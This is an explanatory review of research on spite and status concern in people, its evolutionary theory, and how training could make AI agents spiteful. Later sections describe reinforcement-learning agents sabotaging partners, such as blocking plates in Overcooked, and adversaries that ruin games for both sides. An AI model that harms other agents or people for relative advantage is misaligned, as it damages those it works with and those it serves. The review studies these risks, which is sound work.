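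Behringer and colleagues checked whether these answers reflect comparison with others. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much people compare themselves with others raised the chance of choosing A by 3.7 percentage points for income and 4 points for a child's IQ. They found no clear link for debt. They also suspect that some people chose B for income because they needed the money, in which case the 32.8% figure is too low.

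### Stated and paid-for choices

Survey respondents do not have to live in the world they choose, so their answers have no consequences for them. They may also be embarrassed to admit that they care about status. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, 2025) tried to reduce this embarrassment. They asked Americans to choose between worlds that differed in the respondent's income, the average income in the country, and what other people believed the respondent earned. In one version, participants instead predicted which world most others would choose, and earned $2 for accurate guesses.

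These predictions implied that the average person would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income by 1%. For someone on the average income, this is 16 cents for each dollar the average falls. When people stated their own preferences, the estimate was smaller, and Bottan and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish it from zero. People also predicted that others would want to seem richer, but said that they themselves would rather seem poorer.

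Bottan and colleagues conclude that people hide their concern for status when asked directly. But the bonus rewards an accurate guess about other people, and that guess reflects a person's own preferences only if they assume that others are like them. Bottan and colleagues cite a survey in which most people described their own concern for status as minor compared with everyone else's. Paying for accurate predictions can't show whether people understate their own concern for status or overestimate other people's. In money-burning experiments, people pay for the outcome itself, but the stakes are small.

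Bottan and colleagues estimate that 58.6% of participants would prefer others to be poorer and that the other 41.4% would prefer them to be richer, perhaps because richer societies have better public services. In separate experiments on school grades and car safety, people on average preferred others to do better.

People's concern about relative income seems to be mostly about appearances. Bottan and colleagues estimate that privately knowing you are richer than others matters at most 19.3% as much as having others think you are. Someone who mainly wants to look rich has little reason to destroy a stranger's money in an anonymous experiment, where nobody will know who came out ahead.

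### Neighbours' incomes

Happiness surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on hypothetical choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched American survey respondents to the average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount.

People's satisfaction may depend more on their income rank than on the size of the gap between their income and other people's. *Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) cites British data in which a person's percentile in the income distribution predicted life satisfaction better than either their income or its ratio to the average. It also cites a study of small Danish neighbourhoods, where local income rank predicted people's satisfaction with their finances better than income itself.

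All of these studies are hard to interpret because people choose where to live, and rich areas differ from poor ones in many ways. Luttmer followed the same people over time, which removes some of these differences but not all. A lottery comes closer to an experiment. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of the Dutch Postcode Lottery in which Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won. This finding challenges Luttmer's interpretation, although one windfall next door may feel different from years of living among people who earn more.

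### Colleagues' pay

The best field evidence comes from an experiment by Card and colleagues at three University of California campuses. In 2008 a newspaper, the *Sacramento Bee*, put the salaries of all state employees online. The researchers emailed a random selection of university staff about the website, then surveyed all staff a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19% to almost 50%, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

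Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. These averages include people who received the email but never looked at the site, so the effect on those who looked was probably larger. Employees paid above the median showed no significant change.

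The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department. This pattern looks like envy or inequality aversion, because people who wanted a higher rank or a larger gap over their colleagues would have been pleased to learn that they earned more. When Card and colleagues compared rank with the gap to the median, rank explained the responses better.

Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who received the email were slightly less likely to respond. Card and colleagues therefore sent another group at one campus a similarly worded email about the pay of top administrators. This second email reduced responses by about as much but did not affect the satisfaction of low-paid staff. Neither the missing responses nor the mention of "pay inequality" is therefore likely to explain the result.

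Low-paid employees may also have reacted to what their colleagues' salaries implied about their own future pay. Their satisfaction fell, whereas evidence that they could earn more in future should have raised it. But Card and colleagues acknowledge that someone could expect higher pay in future and still be annoyed about their pay now. Two to three years later, employees in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, though this estimate is imprecise.

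### Last place

Kuziemko and colleagues tested whether people especially dislike being in last place. In their first experiment, 84 participants received different sums of money at random and saw how they ranked. Each then chose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble that had the same average payoff and could raise their rank. Players in last place gambled significantly more often than the others, who all gambled at about the same rate.

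In a second experiment, players held sums one dollar apart and had to give an extra $2 to the person directly above or directly below them. Most players gave it to the person below, even though this meant falling a rank. Players in second-to-last place were less likely to do this, and gave the money to the person above between a quarter and half of the time.

This choice separates concern for rank from other motives unusually well. A linearly spiteful player or a gap-seeker would be indifferent, because someone else gains $2 either way, and an inequality-averse player would always give to the person below. Only a concern for rank gives the second-to-last player a particular reason to give to the person above.

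The result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues that found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found no last-place aversion when they repeated the experiment. They did find it in a modified version that kept each player's rank fixed from round to round, along with a more general dislike of changes in rank order. People may need time to get used to a rank before they mind losing it, but this explanation also needs to be tested in a replication.

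Kuziemko and colleagues also looked for last-place aversion in views on the minimum wage, which was then $7.25. More than 80% of the low-wage workers they surveyed supported raising it. Support was significantly lower among those earning between $7.26 and $8.25, who risked becoming the lowest-paid. But these workers also stood to gain less than those on the minimum, and some may have worried about losing their jobs.

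*Last-place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, describes low-income people who oppose redistribution as "punishing" those just below them. That word is too strong for the experiments, because nobody lost money when a player gave the $2 to the person above, and the player paid nothing to withhold it from the person below.

### Responding to a low rank without harming anyone

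When the only choice is between harming the other person and doing nothing, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that anyone who dislikes being behind will pay to reduce the other person's payoff if the price is low enough.

In ordinary life people have other ways to respond to low relative income. The low-paid employees in California looked for other jobs. Bottan and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to move to areas with lower average incomes, which improves their relative position without making anyone poorer. People can also work harder, though the evidence on effort is mixed. Kuziemko and colleagues cite field research in which people changed how hard they worked after privately learning their rank, but Card and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which workers responded strongly to their own pay and not at all to their co-workers'.

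Some people who dislike being behind support taxing the rich to redistribute income, which could reflect spite or a wish to help those who receive the money. Asking whether they would still support the tax if the government burned the proceeds would be a better test of spite. People who seek rank have less reason to favour redistribution, because a tax that narrows income gaps without changing the order leaves their rank the same.

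People may also want to be ahead but think it wrong to make others poorer. This would help explain why a third of Germans chose world A but very few students in the Czech experiment burned the money of partners who had done them no harm. The difference could also arise because people choose differently in hypothetical situations than in real ones.

### Material reasons to care about rank

Even a purely selfish person can have reasons to care about rank. Suppose a good school has 100 places and takes children who live nearby. Families bid up the price of houses in the area, and the 100 who can pay most get the places. If everyone else's income rises, a family whose income stays the same may lose its place. The parents would want to be richer than other families, without envy or spite, because their child's education depends on it.

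The same applies to anything scarce that goes to whoever ranks highest. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a model by Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite in which people care about relative wealth only because it helps them marry well. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that other people's pursuit of position often imposes large economic costs, as well as hurt feelings, on those who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges.

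Surveys don't remove these material reasons completely. Bottan and colleagues told participants that prices would be the same in both worlds, and tested whether they understood that houses would not cost more where incomes were higher. But 31% got at least two of the three comprehension questions wrong at first. Even with equal prices, schools, employers or potential partners could favour people with higher relative incomes.

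Material advantage would also explain much of why people care more about relative position for some goods than for others. Parents may want their child to be cleverer than other children because universities and employers choose among applicants. A holiday or good health is worth about the same whatever other people have.

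## Theory of when selection favours harming others

Natural selection can favour spite, even though a spiteful individual harms itself to harm others and seems to gain nothing in return. Harming a rival can be worthwhile if success depends on doing better than others, and individuals known to be spiteful may get their way more often. Both arguments apply to any process that keeps successful variants and discards the rest, which includes some ways of training AI systems.

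### Small populations

Suppose that N individuals start with equal payoffs and reproduce in proportion to what they end up with. One mutant pays c to take h from one of the other N − 1 individuals. The mutant's payoff falls by c, and the average payoff of the others falls by h/(N − 1). The mutant therefore gains ground on their average if

h/(N − 1) > c

Suppose a mutant loses c = 1 by inflicting a total loss of h = 3 on the others. In a population of three, the others lose 1.5 on average, which is more than the mutant loses, so selection favours the mutant. In a population of five, they lose only 0.75 on average, so selection favours them.

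Spite can persist once it is common, even though it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose each member of a population of three gives up 1 unit of payoff to destroy 3 units belonging to one of the others, chosen at random. Each member then loses 4 units on average. If one member stopped doing this, that member would still lose 3 units on average, while the two spiteful members would lose an average of 2.5 each.

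An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, in which one mutant has no noticeable effect on the average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) shows that in a finite population, individuals with a stable strategy act both to raise their own payoff and to lower their competitors', and that they do more to harm competitors when the population is smaller. In the linear formula for spite, selection in a population of N favours behaving as if s were 1/(N − 1), which is 0.5 in a population of three and about 0.01 in a population of 100.

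The effect fades in large populations because harming one victim barely changes average fitness. But an act that lowers every competitor's fitness by h lowers their average by h, however many there are.

A firm can get ahead of a competitor by giving up some of its own profit to reduce the competitor's profit by more. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm produces 5 instead, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12. It has given up 1 to lower its rival's profit by 4. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that, for this reason, the firms that maximise profit are not always the most likely to survive. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of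 war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small groups of countries and find that stable preferences lead countries to reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would otherwise accept, and fight instead.

In AI training, the relevant N is the number of agents whose scores the developer compares. If a developer trains thousands of agents but has them compete in groups of three and keeps only the top scorer in each group, each agent has just two rivals. Macé and colleagues point out that an agent can then improve its chances of being kept by lowering its rivals' scores.

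However, the top scorer is not always the agent that did the harm. Suppose three agents are tied at 10 and one gives up 1 point to lower another's score by 3. The scores become 9, 7 and 10, and the bystander wins. If the scores start at 10, 11 and 8 instead, the agent on 10 can win by attacking the leader in the same way, which changes the scores to 9, 8 and 8. Keeping only the top scorer therefore favours attacks on close rivals more than indiscriminate harm.

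### Winning one encounter at a time

Spite can spread even in very large populations if individuals replace, or are copied by, those they beat. In the standard model, called the replicator dynamic, a type spreads if it earns more than the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, instead compare the two individuals in each encounter, and the loser may switch to the winner's type. If type i earns a_ij against type j, and x_i is the share of type i in the population, that share changes at the rate

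x_i · Σ_j x_j (a_ij − a_ji)

Morgan and Steiglitz also consider selection that depends partly on these comparisons, with weight w, and partly on average payoffs. This is equivalent to the standard model with payoffs of a_ij − w·a_ji, which is linear spite with s = w. Giving up c to reduce an opponent's payoff by h then spreads if w·h exceeds c, regardless of population size.

They illustrate this with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight at a cost. In simulations with 1,000 animals, a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6, the number of hawks settled at 667 when w was 0 and at 815 when w was 0.1. When w was 0.2, the whole population became hawks, and the average animal lost 0.1 per contest, compared with a gain of about 0.07 when w was 0.

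Hawks spread past 667 because they beat every dove they meet, even though they earn less than doves on average. They take resources from doves for themselves, and their losses come from fights with other hawks. So the example is better evidence that pairwise selection favours aggression that brings losses to the aggressor than that it favours harm for its own sake. Morgan and Steiglitz expect w to be small in nature, because success in the wider population matters too.

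### Harming other types

Biologists' more general condition for spite to evolve is that harm falls disproportionately on individuals of other types. Let r be the probability that an individual meets someone of a different type instead of a random member of the population. Spite spreads if r > c/h. In a population of N, r is 1/(N − 1) even if individuals meet at random, because they can't meet themselves. This gives the same condition as before.

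Family ties can have a similar effect when the victim is less closely related to the attacker than average, which biologists call negative relatedness. Watson and colleagues describe examples of spite in animals as extremely rare, partly because it is hard to show that the spiteful animal doesn't benefit later.

### How spite can support fair offers

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, found that spite can make fair behaviour more common. In their model, individuals play the ultimatum game as both proposer and responder. Proposers offer either half of the resource or a smaller share, which is a tenth in the main simulations. Responders either accept any offer or insist on half. The spiteful strategy is to offer a tenth and reject offers of a tenth.

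When individuals met at random, selection eliminated the spiteful strategy, and in about 71% of simulations everyone ended up making and accepting low offers. When a responder refuses an offer of a tenth, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so spiteful individuals can invade such a population once r exceeds 1/9. At r = 0.15, no population ended up in this selfish state, and the average share of fair offers was 61%, compared with 29% when individuals met at random.

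Most populations at r = 0.15 were a mixture of spiteful individuals and individuals who offered half and accepted anything. Fair offers survive because a responder who refuses half loses as much as the proposer does, so a spiteful responder gains nothing by refusing. But spiteful individuals never make fair offers, and they became more common as r rose further. By r = 0.3, the share of fair offers had fallen to 44%.

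Forber and Smead suggest that the small groups of early humans may have produced enough negative assortment (a high enough r) to matter. If low offers were a tenth of the total, however, population size alone would undermine the selfish strategy only in groups of fewer than ten. Hostility between groups, which they also mention, could have had a larger effect.

Later models support parts of this account. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) also found that spite promotes fairness in finite populations and that altruism inhibits it. But it cites an earlier model in which fairness evolved in finite populations without any other mechanism, so spite isn't necessary. Two large experiments with people also provide some support. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) found that people who reject low offers fall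 into two groups. When they could divide money however they liked, one group shared it fairly and the other, which the researchers call spiteful, did not.

In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) produced spite without biasing who meets whom. Prejudiced players in their model make better offers to each other and demand less from each other, and do the reverse with everyone else. In large populations, the share of spiteful players jumped to about half once the prejudice was strong enough for two spiteful, prejudiced players to accept each other's offers, which let them prosper by cooperating among themselves. The jump disappeared when the researchers kept the hostility to outsiders but removed the favouritism. The result is therefore better evidence about loyalty within groups than about general spite.

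*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models players who divide the yield of a renewable resource, and every agreement depletes the resource. If the resource grows slowly, spite dominates while it is scarce. Rejected offers then let the resource recover, which promotes fairness. Because rejection has this delayed benefit, it counts as spite only if one ignores the future.

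Spite can also become more successful as cooperation becomes more valuable. In another 2014 model by Forber and Smead, prosocial individuals give their partners a benefit b in place of a baseline payoff of 1, while spiteful individuals give up a of their own payoff to withhold it. Withholding the benefit harms the partner by b − 1, so in a population of size N, selection favours spite if (b − 1)/(N − 1) exceeds a. With N = 100 and a = 0.1, b must exceed 10.9.

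*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* proposes a partial solution: two spiteful individuals suffer an extra loss when they meet. This can stop spite from taking over, but the first spiteful mutant can still gain ground because it has no other spiteful individual to meet. If b is 26 and the extra loss is 1, spite has an advantage only while there are at most 16 spiteful individuals in the population of 100.

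### Spite as a commitment

In all of these models, a spiteful individual gains only relative to others, or with help from its own group. It can also end up with more for itself if others know about its spite and respond to it. In an ultimatum game, a proposer who knows that the responder is selfish can offer almost nothing. If the proposer knows that the responder has s = 1/4, and will therefore refuse less than a fifth, the proposer does best by offering a fifth. The responder's spite makes its threat to refuse low offers credible, and it never has to carry out that threat.

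Economists study when selection favours harming others using the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, players act rationally on whatever preferences they have, but selection depends only on their material payoffs. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* found that spite is stable under a wide range of conditions.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a simple version. A player who chooses a, against an opponent who chooses b, earns

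a(κb + m − a)

Here m is a positive constant, and κ is negative if each player's action hurts the other and positive if it helps. Possajennikov showed that the only evolutionarily stable preference puts a weight of κ/(2 − κ) on the other player's payoff. If κ is 0.5, the weight is 1/3, so the player is altruistic. The two-firm market has κ = −1 and m = 12, so the weight is −1/3 and the player is spiteful, with s = 1/3.

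The table shows what happens in that market.

| Firms | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One spiteful, and its selfish rival knows | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.28 and 12.96 |
| One spiteful, and its selfish rival doesn't know | 4.67 and 4 | 15.56 and 13.33 |
| Both spiteful, and both know | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

A rival that knows it faces a spiteful firm expects high output and cuts its own, so the spiteful firm earns more than it would if it were selfish. Selection then favours spite even in a large population. Once both firms are spiteful, they earn less than two selfish firms would, but a firm that switched back to selfishness would earn even less, 12.96.

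The advantage depends on the rival knowing that the firm is spiteful. If the rival keeps producing 4, the spiteful firm earns 15.56, less than the 16 it could have earned. Possajennikov found that when players have incomplete information, only selfish preferences are stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's preferences, because players who meet repeatedly can learn them. They acknowledge that this assumption is substantial, since players often gain by misrepresenting what they want.

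### Opponents that refuse to give way

The commitment also fails against opponents that don't respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who stick to one action regardless of the opponent's preferences. In the market, a firm that always produces 4 earns 13.33 against the spiteful firm, more than the 12.96 it would earn by backing down. Once such players can evolve, spite is no longer the only possible outcome, because selfish preferences and fixed actions can also persist. No strategy is then evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

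A player with preferences has to work out the best response to each opponent. A player with a fixed action can skip this calculation. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if it reduces fitness even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the action that selfish players would choose.

The result can reverse when players face several games, because learning a separate action for each game also carries a penalty, and one general preference may carry a smaller one. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who faced two games. When one game had strong negative effects (κ = −0.75) and the other had weak positive ones (κ = 0.05), spite evolved even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of play. But they deliberately set the penalty for extra actions just high enough for selection to favour general preferences. The simulations therefore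 show that spite can evolve under such penalties, but not how often real penalties are that high.

### Four routes to spite in machine learning

Macé and colleagues propose four ways in which an AI system could acquire spite. One is commitment, where training could favour a spiteful agent because other agents learn to give in to it. They expect this mainly in games like Chicken, where the more likely one player is to stand firm, the less the other gains by doing so. The same property makes the rival firm cut its output in the market example.

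Spite could also be a direct proxy for reward. In a zero-sum game, or when only the top scorer survives, an agent that wants others to do badly will tend to score well. This holds even if other agents do not know its preferences and concede nothing. This route to spite therefore seems the easiest to predict from the training design, though an agent could learn to harm its rivals in a game without coming to value harm.

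Third, the system might learn spite from human data, for example from people who favour pointless retaliation. People could also pass on a competitive attitude by mistake. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss.

Finally, a system could become spiteful by generalising badly from training that didn't reward spite. For example, several agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. An agent might then punish far too harshly when it meets a defector after training. Macé and colleagues suggest that human revenge may be a similar failure, since people take revenge even on those they will never meet again.

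### Differences between evolution and gradient training

Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to improve its score. The evolutionary models make several assumptions that often fail for this kind of training.

These models assume that successful individuals replace less successful ones. A network trained by gradient descent on its own reward has no competitors that could replace it, so another agent's loss helps it only if its reward counts that loss or the loss leads to a later gain. Economists have found a similar difference between firms that copy each other and firms that learn from their own results. In the two-firm market, the firm with the higher output always earns more while the price is above zero, so copying the more profitable firm drives output up until profits disappear. *An Illustration of the Essential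 Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) simulated both kinds of learning in such a market. Firms that learned from each other reached the competitive outcome, while firms that learned individually reached the selfish equilibrium.

*Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) questioned the result for individual learning, and *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning* attributes the disagreement partly to the spite effect. So individual learning may not be enough to avoid spiteful outcomes in every set-up. Developers can also recreate the evolutionary pressure by training many networks and keeping the winners. An objective based on relative performance has the same effect without a population, because it rewards an agent for its rivals' losses.

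Gradient descent may also fail to find the benefits of commitment. While the rival produces 4, a firm lowers its own profit by moving from 4 towards the spiteful output, so a learner that treats its rival as fixed will move back. The firm benefits only once the rival has adapted. A developer who compares fully trained agents could still select for spite, and so could a training method that accounts for how opponents learn.

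Spite spreads in the evolutionary models because it hurts competitors of a different type. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so the victim is the same type as the attacker. This should weaken selection for spite if the developer judges the copies by their combined score. But if each copy learns only from its own reward, the other's losses don't discourage it from causing harm.

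The indirect models also assume that preferences are separate traits that offspring inherit. A network may instead learn habits for particular situations, like the fixed-action players of DiGiovanni and colleagues, and it is unclear whether training penalises each extra habit in the way their model does. Spite in a language model also need not begin as a rare mutation, because the model learns from human writing before any reward training and may start with some spiteful tendencies. Macé and colleagues note that such early tendencies may not carry over into a system's final goals, in which case reducing spite early in training would achieve little.

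## Experiments with agents trained together

Agents trained by reinforcement learning readily learn to harm each other when doing so increases their own reward. It is much less clear whether they ever come to value harm for its own sake. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments for other reasons, such as making agents cooperate or improving their reasoning.

### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in a simple game on a two-dimensional grid. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected, and apples grew back after a delay. The agents could also fire a beam at each other, and two hits removed an agent from the game for a while. Hits did not directly change either agent's score. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and much less when they were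 plentiful.

Self-interest explains this well. While the rival was away, the shooter had the apples to itself, which mattered most when apples were scarce. A spiteful agent would also have had a reason to fire when apples were plentiful, because the removed rival would still have missed out on them.

Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied a larger group in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In their game, apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby, so agents that picked too many could ruin an orchard for everyone. The agents first learned to strip the orchard and later learned to knock each other out with the beam. The apples then recovered because fewer agents were active at a time. On maps where walled areas had few entrances, some agents kept others out and harvested their own area sustainably, which made rewards more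 unequal.

In both studies, harming the other agent raised the attacker's own reward, so the attacks were not spiteful. The attackers gave up only the time it took to aim and fire.

### Building in social preferences

Researchers can also give agents social preferences directly by adding a term to the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to groups of five agents. They compared running averages of the agents' rewards because agents in these games rarely score at the same moment.

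The experiments used two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest is set in an orchard like the one Pérolat and colleagues used. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. In both games, agents can fine each other. The agent imposing the fine loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

Agents that disliked being ahead cooperated more in Cleanup. In Harvest, a dislike of being behind worked better, because agents with this preference fined those who took too many apples. Even one such agent in a group of five improved the outcome. This built-in envy helped the group because it made some agents willing to harm others. But imposing a fine reduced an agent's own reward so little that an agent with s just above 0.02 would also have done it.

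McKee and colleagues (2020) gave agents different social value orientations, from selfish to altruistic, and found that agents trained in mixed populations learned better and more general strategies than those trained among agents like themselves. Most work of this kind makes agents kinder or fairer. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one study that set the weights on others' rewards at random, but always above zero, so it could not produce a spiteful agent.

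They also use the prisoner's dilemma to show how competitive preferences change a game. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. A player who cares only about the difference between the two payoffs gains 5 in both cases. An outside fine of 3 for defecting would stop the selfish player but not the competitive one.

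### Letting motives evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved the agents' social preferences. Each agent had a small "reward network" that converted the rewards of all five players into a bonus or penalty added to the agent's own points. The agents learned to act by reinforcement learning, while a slower evolutionary process copied and mutated the more successful reward networks.

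The results depended on whose scores selection used and how agents were grouped. When selection used each agent's own score and groups formed at random, reward networks didn't help in Cleanup, where agents ended up with nothing, and helped only moderately in Harvest. When all five players shared one network and selection used the group's total score, they did about as well as agents with the hand-designed inequality aversion. Selection on individual scores also worked if the experimenters grouped cooperative agents together.

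In Harvest, agents with individually selected networks fined each other more than agents that shared a network based on past rewards. An agent lost 1 point for each fine it imposed and gained nothing immediately, so the extra fines could be a sign of spite. But the agents may have been retaliating or driving rivals away from apples. Agents that shared a network based on expected future rewards also fined each other more, so individual selection wasn't the only cause. Wang and colleagues describe the individually selected networks as selfish. Spite would have brought little advantage in selection, because in a population of 50, taking 50 points from one agent lowers the average score of the 49 rivals by just over 1 point, while the agent that imposes the fine loses 1 point.

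Selection on group scores didn't produce pure kindness either. In Cleanup, the evolved network mostly rewarded agents when others did well. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to stop others from taking too many apples.

### Rewarding an agent for another's loss

Some training methods reward an agent directly for another agent's loss, usually to find weaknesses. An adversary learns to make a "victim" do badly, and the victim learns to cope. This works in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the adversary can ruin the game for both sides. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage.

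One of their examples is the following game. Payoffs are written (victim, adversary).

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Victim plays B | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) |

Both players do well if the victim plays A and the adversary plays C, or if the victim plays B and the adversary plays D. But an adversary trained only to minimise the victim's payoff plays E, which gives the victim −1 whether it plays A or B. The victim therefore learns nothing useful. The adversary also gets −1, though it could have had 2 or 3.

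This objective is like the linear formula for spite with a very large s, because it ignores the adversary's own payoff. If the victim plays A, a spiteful adversary prefers D to C once s is above 2/3, since switching to D lowers its own payoff by 2 and the victim's by 3. It prefers E to D only if s is above 1, because moving from D to E lowers both payoffs by 1. An adversary trained to maximise its lead would be indifferent between D and E against A, and would prefer D against B. Self-sabotage in this game therefore comes from ignoring the adversary's own payoff, and a relative objective needn't cause it.

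Lauffer and colleagues propose allowing only strategies that are the best reply to something the partner might do. In the example, C is the best reply to A, and D is the best reply to B. E is never the best reply, so the rule excludes it.

Their training method, rational policy gradient, enforces this rule with an extra agent called a manipulator. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to maximise its own reward there. The manipulator has the hostile goal. It predicts how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and uses this to steer the adversary towards strategies that do badly with the real victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. The adversary also trains a little with the agents it will later face, so that the manipulator can't succeed just by leaving it unprepared for them.

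The researchers tested rational policy gradient in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. One existing method, adversarial diversity, is meant to produce different styles of play by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with other agents. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. They stood in front of the plates so that the other agent couldn't finish a dish, rather than finding a different way to cook. CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage, had the same problem, with scores of 220 and 2. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 with both kinds of partner.

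In another game, Lauffer and colleagues added a square that took 0.1 points from both agents for every step either of them stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to use it against unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with the new method avoided it.

The new method can still find weaknesses. One kitchen agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that the method had trained to move around the kitchen in the opposite direction. Such a partner is hard to work with but not destructive, since it would do well with someone who moved the same way. However, the method made adversarial diversity about three times slower, and Lauffer and colleagues cannot guarantee that it always produces strategies that satisfy their rule.

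The rule still permits some harm that lowers the adversary's own payoff. If the victim in the example plays A, the adversary may still play D, giving up 2 to take 3 from the victim, because D would be the best reply to B. The rule also permits threats. In Chicken, if one player stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1, but if both stand firm, each loses 10. The adversary always stood firm, with or without the fix, and forced the victim to yield.

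All of these agents were following their training objective, so their sabotage isn't evidence of spite.

### Learned punishment

Punishment is harder to interpret, because harming a defector can benefit the punisher later. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups of five agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), someone from another pair (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, but agents that punished a defector got some points back.

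The agents learned to punish only when punishing gained them points overall. With a refund of 7, an agent that punished a defector still lost 3 points. Agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed, even when punishers gained a better reputation and agents could choose their partners by reputation. With a refund of 12, an agent that punished a defector gained 2 points, and agents learned both to punish and to cooperate.

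Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishment of cooperators unjust. Agents got no refund for it, so they gave up 10 points to take 3 from a cooperator, which would make sense for a linearly spiteful agent only if s were above 3.3. Yet under direct punishment, unjust punishment was common early in training and discouraged cooperation. It faded once agents learned that only punishing defectors was worthwhile. Under third-party punishment, some unjust punishment persisted to the end of training.

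Spite is unlikely to explain why unjust punishment persisted, since nothing in the agents' rewards favoured spite. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly under third-party punishment that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Random choices may also have contributed, because the agents still made a fifth of their punishment decisions at random at the end of training. But this was also true under direct punishment, where unjust punishment faded.

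Unjust punishment reduced the group's overall earnings. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. But groups with only direct punishment earned the most overall, because they punished least once cooperation was established. Groups with both kinds earned the least. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not show that the punishment was worthwhile.

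### Deterrence and excess

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents that punish only when punishment works. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats those actions as defections and punishes the more harmful ones more severely. It also tracks whether defections fell after earlier punishments, and punishes less often if they didn't.

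In a public-goods game with several levels of contribution, agents punished complete free-riders at full strength, partial contributors at 70% to 79% of full strength, and full contributors not at all. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. The two agents' combined score was 24.6 with the full method and almost zero when an untrained network identified the defections.

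Reducing ineffective punishment made almost no difference to scores when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It mattered against opponents programmed to always defect. Agents without this feature kept punishing these opponents frequently, while agents with it punished them less over time.

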